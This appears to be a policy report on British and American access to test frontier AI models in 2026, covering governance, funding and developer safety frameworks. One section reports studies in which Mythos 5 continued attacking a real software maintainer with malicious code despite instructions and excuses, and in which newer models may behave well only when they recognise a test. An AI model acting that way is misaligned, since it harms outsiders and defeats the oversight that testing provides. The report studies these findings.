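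The reports differ in some details. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, while Stan and Reuters describe a request. No text has become public, and none of these reports names a law that would have made the request binding. Butcher also lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose models AISI could see again, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The request may have reached Google too, or one of the accounts may be imprecise.

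The table shows how well each part of the story is supported.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Models acted against real people during a British test | AISI's own report, and Anthropic's later analysis |
| AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release | A Financial Times report, and an acknowledgement by AISI's director |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | AISI and the Cabinet Office |
| ONCD asked two developers to wait for American tests | Unnamed people, including one American and one British official |
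| The request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | Press reports, without confirmation from Anthropic |
| The administration reversed the request | A Telegraph report, without confirmation from the White House when Reuters asked |

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic has not explained its decision, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from what else it did and said at the time.

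Most reports point to the American request, and Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it. But a British test of Mythos 5.1 before its release would have taken place in August, and nobody has said publicly whether ONCD had made its request by then. Butcher dates the White House's order to September and writes that it prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. Both can be true only if the order arrived on launch day or led Anthropic to keep withholding a model that was already out.

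Export rules are a weaker explanation, at least legally. The government had lifted its June controls on Anthropic's previous models two months earlier, and no new control on Mythos 5.1 is publicly known. But after June, Anthropic continued to work out with officials which partners could use Mythos 5, and it described Mythos 5.1 in similar terms. It had good reason to fear that sharing a stronger model abroad without asking would bring another letter from the Commerce Department. That fear alone could explain its decision, even if ONCD made no request.

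The July incident is a third possible explanation, because a cautious developer might have decided that AISI was not ready. On 31 August, the day before the launch, Anthropic described its response to the British accident and its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It set new requirements that outside partners must meet before they can run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. It had also paused some outside hacking tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI was still repairing its systems and did not publish an account of the changes until 1 October, when it wrote that some work remained.

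If security had been the only concern, however, Anthropic could have let AISI test the model without internet access, as OpenAI did with Astra. It could also have offered tests of other dangers, or of the version with full safeguards. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access to Mythos 5.1 either, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web. ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks. It is not known to have had an accident like AISI's.

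Commercial caution probably played some part. In June Anthropic had lost its best general model for 19 days because of a decision in Washington, and the British government had no comparable way to hurt it. British officials who spoke to the Financial Times saw the company as falling into line with the Trump administration. Anthropic is less likely to have wanted to avoid awkward findings, since it later worked closely with AISI on the July incident, and the two shared and discussed what they found.

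On balance, nationality explains the decision better than AISI's security record. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, kept it from at least two European public bodies, and said it was working with the US government on who would get access next. It is still unknown whether Anthropic was following a specific request or anticipating one. Either way, American officials had a say in whether a British government body could examine the model.

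### Whether the policy covered every new model

The senior administration official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been policy with "every new frontier model". The official did not say whether "this" meant that American testers see each model first or that British testers must wait until the Americans have finished. GPT-6 Astra is the obvious model for testing either version of the claim.

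AISI tested Astra before its public release, so a policy against any British testing before release cannot have covered every new model. A policy that the Americans test first could have covered every new model, if they finished with Astra before AISI started. Neither OpenAI nor the US government seems to have published the order in which the two countries tested Astra, so the statement could be true in this narrower sense.

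Mythos Preview makes even the narrower version doubtful for the spring. AISI published its results within a week of the announcement, while the American institute, which may have started first, was reportedly still testing the model. The official may have meant only models released since the president's June order. If so, the policy, which was said to cover every model, had only a short history.

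The request also counts against the official's account. If developers had been holding each new model back from the British until American tests were complete, ONCD would have had little reason to ask two of them to do so. ONCD may have been reminding them of an existing understanding, or extending to ordinary releases a practice that had begun with Mythos 5. If the Telegraph was right, the administration dropped the request less than three weeks after it became public.

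### What each side said

The senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners. This argument has some force for models that are very good at hacking, because a government that sees such a model early can find and repair weaknesses in its own networks before others learn to exploit them.

The reason for making British testers wait while the Americans work is less clear. British tests would not slow American repairs, and since both countries use much of the same software, the British might find flaws that matter to both. Waiting makes sense if sharing a model early raises the risk of a leak or an accident. The July incident gave officials grounds to worry about that, but the American official does not mention it in any of the reports.

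Replying for the British government, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. The spokesperson did not criticise Anthropic and said that AISI continued to work closely with the company. A criminal using an American model could attack a British hospital as easily as an American one, so Britain has a reason to know what the model can do. This does not show that Britain must run the test itself. Prompt access to a thorough American result might serve the same purpose, although American public reports on American models have been rare since 2024.

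Both governments could cite the Bletchley statement of 2023. It gave a model's home country a role in testing the model and left other countries to protect their own citizens, without giving either role priority.

Neither developer publicly took a side in September. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Both had spoken favourably of outside testing in August, after the testing accidents. Anthropic said it looked forward to "partnering with the UK AISI" to learn more about the July incident, and an OpenAI spokesperson, speaking of the separate accident at Irregular, called independent testing "essential", Axios reported. Neither company said then that the American government should have priority. They avoided offending either government by staying silent in September, which also means that no developer has publicly accepted an American right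 to test first.

Outside commentators drew bolder conclusions. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, wrote that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. In that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He thought any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years was "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex blamed a system that relies on companies to volunteer their models, and wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory.

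The British government did not announce such a law in October. Butcher reports that Narayan was to say in a speech on 12 October that AI companies cannot be left to regulate themselves. He was also to announce changes to a cybersecurity bill that would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. These changes would give the government more information about attacks but would not require developers to show AISI a model.

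### Two readings of the same incident

On 23 October Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did in July. Both examined alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. They agreed on much of what had gone wrong. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but that they differed on whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they had become better at noticing when they were being tested.

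Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported the British study in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They cut off the record of the most serious run just before the attack and gave the model a summary of its work so far in place of the full record. They edited the summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the attack.

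After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it keep working, it continued the attack in every trial, even after 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 trials. They concluded that the model probably engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, finding poor excuses for whatever let it finish the task. For example, it took a file meant for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

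Anthropic had reached a similar view on 9 September in its study of the four earlier incidents. In July it had described three of them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too much on Claude's account of its own beliefs.

Each organisation also built simulated hacking exercises to see whether other models would do something similar. AISI used 100 scenarios and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic recreated an exercise with no permitted solution and measured how often a model took a severely harmful action.

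| Anthropic model | British test | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | About 80% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | About 30% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | About 30% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not yet released |

The percentages in the two columns are not directly comparable, because the exercises and the definitions of harm differed. Both columns show a large fall after Mythos 5. Anthropic's own test gave worse results than AISI's for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, so the dispute was not over whether AISI had judged the newer models more harshly.

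Anthropic's case for better training rested on evidence outsiders do not have. It examined its training data and models going back to the Claude 4 series and found that biased reasoning had generally become less common. In an experiment, adding more exercises in good conduct to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Anthropic put this forward as a hypothesis. It had not found a single root cause and was cautious about applying simulation results to the real world.

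Järviniemi and colleagues looked for signs that the models recognised what was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its transcripts. The later Anthropic models did so much more often and were better at identifying the purpose of the exercise when asked. Their improvement could therefore come from recognising the test and behaving well during it. The researchers did not rule out better training as the cause, but they could not confidently credit it.

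A model's suspicions can distort these results in two opposite ways. If it thinks its target is fake, it may attack more freely than it would in real life and look worse than it is. If it thinks somebody is checking its conduct, it may hold back and look better. GPT-6 Astra shows the first problem. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of the British scenarios, but in 89 per cent of transcripts it stated that its tool results were fabricated. AISI pointed out that the attacks were still outside Astra's instructions.

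Anthropic's later figures make the British concern harder to dismiss. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the company's measurements from inside its models. The model's apparent awareness of a test influenced a choice it made in 43 per cent of the test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In cheema's view, Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, the number that would help most to settle the disagreement.

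Both explanations could be right, since training can improve both a model's conduct and its ability to recognise a test. For now the British researchers' conclusion is safer, because they claim less. They acknowledged that they lacked the information about training needed for a confident explanation. Anthropic is better placed to settle the question, since it can train versions of a model with and without the extra exercises.

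No release depended on the answer, because both companies had already released every model in the study. But British evidence had probably affected Anthropic's assessment of its own models. On 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Mythos 5.1, a model it had not let AISI test. It attributed the change to recent disclosures about hacking tests. AISI's report was one of several such disclosures, most of which came from Anthropic.

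The two organisations had no procedure for deciding between their readings, but they agreed on how to handle the evidence. A few researchers on each side could study the full transcripts, and a larger group could see versions with sensitive details removed. AISI also arranged to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review. The British account of these arrangements does not mention the American institute.

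### British access in December 2026

AISI had recovered some access by 23 October. Järviniemi and colleagues ran Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with their hacking filters off and could read the models' full reasoning, which ordinary customers could not. They do not say when Anthropic provided this access, so it may have come before or after the reported reversal. In either case, both models were already on the market. The study shows that the break in access to Mythos 5.1 was temporary, but not that testing before release had resumed.

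Nobody has publicly confirmed a British test of the next round of models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. AISI had posted nothing about them on its website by 25 November. That is weak evidence that it had not tested them, because AISI took several weeks to publish its work on the first GPT-6 Astra, many of its tests never become public, and ministers have refused to say which models it has access to. If the Telegraph's report was correct, developers were free to share these models with Britain, but the evidence does not show whether they did.

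In September, The Next Web suggested that Anthropic's next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and Kelly described it as the second model in a month that Anthropic had reportedly kept from AISI. The 5.2 generation, out by 12 November, was the first real test after the reversal. If AISI examined it before release, neither Anthropic nor AISI seems to have said so publicly.

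No new written terms for British access are public either. None of Britain's 2025 memoranda with developers expressly promises access before release. Google DeepMind's comes closest, so Britain's case for access to Gemini 4 has the best written support. The arrangement for the July transcripts covers past tests, not future models.

The reported reversal removed an American objection, but each developer could still decide whether to let AISI test its models. The administration has not published a text of the reversal, if one exists, so developers and British officials cannot point to a public commitment if the White House asks for another delay.

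## The American institute's independence and capacity in autumn 2026

The September request to keep new models from the British institute came from a White House office. The Commerce Department body that tests models for the United States had no known part in it. By then that body was in a weak position, with a small budget and no permanent director, and it had stopped publishing evaluations. In November the Associated Press reported that its staff were also answering informally to the White House.

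### A new name for the same tasks

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any human. The order applies the term to all AI, so the institute did not have to stop testing ordinary systems. The Commerce Department's web page *Super Intelligence* describes the change as an update to the department's communications.

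The mandate did not change with the name. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a partner page that still uses the old name, describes the institute's work as "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". NIST now uses the same phrase with "SI" in place of "AI". All six tasks from 2025 remain, including the focus on "demonstrable risks" and the duty to resist burdensome foreign regulation. The list of partner agencies still includes the "Department of Defense", which the administration now calls the Department of War. Whoever updated the text seems to have replaced one term without reconsidering the rest.

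The institute may be renamed again. On 25 June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Two departures and an informal line to the White House

The main account of the institute's position that autumn is ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the news agency that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

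The report does not name the office. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is the obvious candidate, because it led the August meeting on the testing framework and reportedly made the September request about Britain, but nobody has confirmed that it is the office involved. Formally, the institute is still part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. The new arrangement is informal, so there may be no document setting out the White House office's powers. The office might only receive results early, or it might also choose which models to test and ask for changes to the findings.

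The White House had already intervened in the choice of director. In April it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI policy news site Transformer. The article attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The Associated Press wrote that Burns was "fired", but he may have kept another post. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) corrected an earlier statement that he would leave the institute.

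Chris Fall, previously an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

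Burns's removal probably did more damage to the institute than the vacancy, because it gave future directors a reason to worry about displeasing the White House. The vacancy alone doesn't explain the institute's weakness, since the British institute had an interim director when it published its first trends report and its results on Mythos Preview.

### What the institute published after the halt

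According to Gizmodo, the officials who ordered the pause in public reports in June included the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Senator Budd addressed his letter of 26 June to Cairncross and one other person, so he was asking for publication from an official who had reportedly helped to stop it. Budd wrote more than a month before Representative Khanna's August letter to the commerce secretary, to which the Associated Press dates Congress's questions.

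The institute was still publishing evaluations in July, although the news agency's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is right for the autumn. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) records that on 17 July the institute released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute also came out that month. In late November GLM-5.2 was still listed under "News and Updates" on the institute's page, and no later evaluation seems to have appeared.

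The pause was meant to last only while agencies implemented the June order, but the reports did not resume after the White House called the testing framework complete in August. Agencies may still have had other parts of the order to carry out.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI's full report on the Chinese model, covers hacking, software, science, mathematics, safeguards and resistance to agent hijacking. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tests that asked it to build a working exploit without stating a harmful purpose.

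An appendix gives scores for three American models, including Mythos Preview, on which CAISI had apparently published nothing in the spring.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits | 57% | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 66% | 71% | 48% | 39% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 80% | 78% | 61% | 42% |

Mythos Preview was well ahead on the exploit test, in which a model receives a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and tries to turn it into the most powerful attack it can. GPT-5.5's lead on the capture-the-flag challenges was small enough to be due to chance.

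These scores are relevant to the dispute over whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. In the British tests, GPT-5.5 did as well as the first version of Mythos Preview at taking over a simulated company network. The American exploit scores are better evidence for Anthropic's account, although CAISI may have tested the newer version of the model, which also beat GPT-5.5 in Britain. Either way, the American results added evidence that the British ones lacked, but they came three months after the announcement, in a report about a different model.

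CAISI had published little about American models before June, so readers lost less information about them in the halt than one might expect. CAISI seems to have issued no separate report on an American model since the joint tests of 2024. The main loss since July has been its regular assessments of Chinese models, which included American ones for comparison.

### The two institutes compared

The Associated Press put the American institute's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In July Transformer wrote that the British institute had almost six times as much money as the American one. The ratios differ mostly because Transformer puts the American budget at about $15 million, counting an extra $5 million a year from a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year,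 so the £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing that The New York Times reported in May must cover several years.

| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 100 (May 2026) | Less than a third of the British number (July 2026) |
| Money | £360 million in total government backing (May 2026) | Up to $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2026, or about $15 million with the loan (July 2026) |
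| Evaluations published from July to November 2026 | Kimi K3, jointly (July), GPT-6 Astra (September), Mythos 5 and later Anthropic models (October) | Kimi K3, jointly, and GLM-5.2 (both July) |
| Domains | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation of people (May 2026), alignment (October 2026) | Priority for hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons (November 2026) |
| Classified expertise | Staff from the intelligence agencies (May 2026), work with the National Cyber Security Centre (July 2026) | Chairs a task force with members from more than ten agencies (May 2026) |

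The American institute's best claim to an advantage is its access to classified expertise. Its task force, TRAINS, began in November 2024, and its members included the NSA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members contribute expertise and equipment, and take part in joint risk assessments. The laboratories can check whether a model's answer about nuclear materials is dangerous, which few private testers could do. The British institute has its own links to intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, and outsiders cannot tell which arrangement works better.

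The institute chairs the task force, but that role does not give it authority over the members. Its mandate is to lead *unclassified* evaluations, while the June order gives the NSA director the central role in the classified process. The institute can therefore use classified information without having the final say on findings that depend on it.

According to Transformer, the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none that CAISI found. Some American findings may be too sensitive to publish, and CAISI's discovery of a way to take over ChatGPT Agent in 2025 shows that a small staff can find serious flaws. In July, CAISI's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI, and Transformer noted that many people rated its technical staff among the strongest in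 Washington. The Associated Press has since reported departures.

Whether the institute gets more money depends largely on Congress. The House committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, although Congress would still have to appropriate it. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million in an amendment he then withdrew. Roll Call quotes him as saying that it was not yet possible to know how much the institute needed. The committee's chairman also favoured a larger sum. According to Transformer, a House rule stopped the bill from exceeding $20 million.

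The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger institute within the Commerce Department, with its own high-security computing facilities. These would make it less dependent on other agencies for its most sensitive tests. Its budget of $20 million a year would still be about a quarter of the British institute's.

### The safety pact and the president's task force

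On the same day as the renaming order, the White House unveiled the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact in which six developers committed to independent audits and internal controls. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". By 8 November his administration had not said how it would monitor what they did.

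On 4 October, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). In May officials were arguing over whether to give the intelligence agencies a larger part in evaluating models. Clayton's leadership of the task force suggests that the agencies have since gained influence.

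The task force is to put the accord into practice. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could take over part of CAISSI's mandate, which includes developing guidelines and helping industry write voluntary standards. If the companies wrote the standards themselves, CAISSI might end up testing models against the industry's rules.

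In October the task force also issued an instruction to report security incidents. An evaluator could use these reports to find mistakes in its tests, for example if it had judged a model's safeguards strong and users then broke them repeatedly. CAISSI would benefit most if it received the reports directly. Incident reports cannot replace testing before release, because they arrive after something has gone wrong.

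### The case for and against White House control

Critics fear that the White House could change or soften the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would serve the public. The AP compared the institute with the American road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. Buyers can read those crash results without trusting the president's staff, which isn't possible when tests of a model are unpublished.

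The Associated Press reported no case in which the White House had changed a finding, so the concern is still about what the arrangement allows. If the White House asked the institute to test one model before another, it would do little damage to the institute's credibility, but asking it to lower a risk rating before a launch would make all its later ratings suspect. A request to lower a rating would be hard to detect under an informal arrangement.

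Supporters think closer ties could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Fall had reportedly heard about the abilities of Anthropic's models, and his staff seem to have tested them days before the company withdrew them in June. But Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on a decision shaped by rival advisers to the president. The decision-makers might have paid more attention to the institute's view of the safeguards if it had reported directly to them.

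The British institute also works close to the centre of government. In May its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an adviser to the prime minister. The institute still published an unflattering sabotage result about Mythos Preview and, in August, an account of its own testing accident. An institute close to political leaders can evidently still report openly, at least when those leaders tolerate it.

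The American record since April is less encouraging. White House officials removed a director and helped halt publication, and extra funding had not arrived by November. Closer ties might give the institute more influence inside the government, but outsiders would gain little if its reports stayed secret. The House bill would put the institute into law, making it harder to abolish or redirect, though officials could still ignore its findings. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency.

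### Whether an unpublished finding can be decisive

An evaluator can affect a release without publishing its results. Bank supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, and the banks act on them because the supervisors have legal powers. OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 while CAISI did more testing, although the public could not read the results. An unpublished finding can determine whether or when a model is released if both the developer and the officials who can restrict the model know about it.

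CAISI has no legal powers of its own, so its private findings have an effect only if other officials choose to use them. When Commerce restricted Fable 5, outsiders could not tell whether the institute's findings supported the decision. Officials can use a private finding selectively, or cite it to justify a decision they made for other reasons.

Secrecy around the wider testing framework adds to the problem. Protect Democracy sued amid allegations that the framework could hide corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The Information reported that ONCD itself sent the letter declining to produce key documents. Without those documents, outsiders can't check the allegation, though the refusal doesn't prove it.

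A hospital, a bank or a foreign government cannot act on an unpublished American finding. It can use a published British report, even when the American government knows more. The British institute also keeps much of its research private, as The New York Times noted, but it has published enough for other experts to examine its methods. This gives outsiders some reason to trust the results they cannot see.

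CAISSI could publish more without giving attackers much help. Its July report included hacking scores for three American models, tested with the developers' outer filters switched off, and revealed no working attack. It could publish similar scores for each new American model once it is on sale and the developer no longer needs to keep it secret.

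## Who formally decides that a threshold has been crossed

The US and UK institutes can report a model's capabilities, but company officers decide whether it has crossed a threshold in the developer's safety framework. Neither Anthropic's framework nor Google DeepMind's requires a government test or names either institute. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, and neither institute is known to have taken part in the decision. Unlike the institutes, the European Commission has legal power to act on its findings, but only within the EU market.

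### What the frameworks provide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, leaves the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. After staff assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months, these two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or deployment (section 3.4(3)). Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks (section 3.4(5)).

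Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High, the lower of its two thresholds, until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that rated o1 in 2024, can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*), so a government's finding can only inform it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but it wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

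Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is vaguer about who decides. Before the company releases a model that has reached a threshold, an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable (sections 2.1.2 and 3.1.2). The document does not identify the office or the people, and section 4.1 states only that responsibilities are clearly defined inside the company. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the governance section thin and criticised the reliance on internal judgement.

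Google says it "may" engage governments to inform its practices (section 1.3.2). If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google aims to share information with "appropriate government authorities" (section 5.2). It would do this after making its own assessment, it decides which authorities are appropriate, and the clause doesn't commit it to wait for a reply.

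| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Internal experts (3.4(1)) | Safety Advisory Group | Internal and external experts "as needed" (1.3.3) |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (3.4(3)) | OpenAI's leadership | "Appropriate governance function" (2.1.2, 3.1.2) |
| Part for outsiders | Outside review of some Risk Reports (3.6) | Outside experts inform the work | Google may engage outsiders, including governments (1.3.2) |

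### From a test result to a threshold

Even a company that wanted to follow a government finding would often have to interpret it first, because most of these thresholds describe real-world harm rather than a test score. A model reaches Google's critical level for hacking if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". In the British institute's tests, the newer version of Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. To apply Google's definition to a result like that, someone would have to estimate how many real attackers would use such a model, what they would attack and how well the safeguards would stop them.

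Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons requires a similar judgement. A model crosses it when a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists. Neither institute could establish that with a set of questions about laboratory work, although a worrying result might persuade the company to investigate further.

The four thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None is specifically about hacking, which helps to explain how Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview in April and still write that its framework did not require it to. The two institutes have published more on hacking than on any other subject, and it is the only subject the classified American threshold covers.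 Yet Anthropic has no specific hacking threshold that a government finding could trigger or contradict.

The frameworks also let developers take their competitors into account. Google may consider whether another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, in which case Google's own release would add less risk. Even if the US institute proved that a Google model helps hackers, Google could accept the finding and release the model anyway. Anthropic made a related argument in June when it objected to the withdrawal of Fable 5, saying that less capable models could find the same software flaws.

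Crossing a threshold used to have firmer consequences at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

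Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. For example, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one (Appendix A). The company itself judges whether those conditions hold. An institute that found an Anthropic model above a threshold could therefore hold the company to less than it could have in 2024.

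### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which means that the company observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, probably for reasons related to automation. For example, if AI development normally became nine times as effective in a year, measured by a combination of computing power and better methods, doubling the rate of progress would make it 81 times as effective, because the ninefold gain would happen twice.

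In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if the overall pace of progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be. A developer can have good reasons to change a threshold it wrote, but changes like these make it harder for an outside evaluator to say when the developer has crossed it.

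The evaluation nonprofit METR gave an outside opinion on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying it relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before the disclosure, Anthropic had written in the safety document for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the safety document was about a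 single model and the prospectus was about where the company's research is heading.

A government test of Mythos 5.2 could not have settled whether the threshold had been crossed. The institutes' published work measures what a model can do, while this decision depended on how fast Anthropic's research was moving and why. Outsiders would have needed Anthropic's internal records to check the decision. METR had seen many of those records, but its researchers and Anthropic's were still very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

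On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that he wanted to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Meeting the research threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop releasing models, but the policy allows it to pause whenever it thinks it needs to. The timing suggests that the two decisions were related.

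The pause creates a difficulty for the testing agreements, whose announced terms cover access before and after a public release. A model that the company keeps for its own staff may have no release date, yet it could still matter a great deal, especially if it is speeding up research on its successors. Neither government has published a term specifying when its institute would get access to such a model.

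### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, private evaluators gained a kind of access that neither institute is known to have. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI gave standing access that autumn to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

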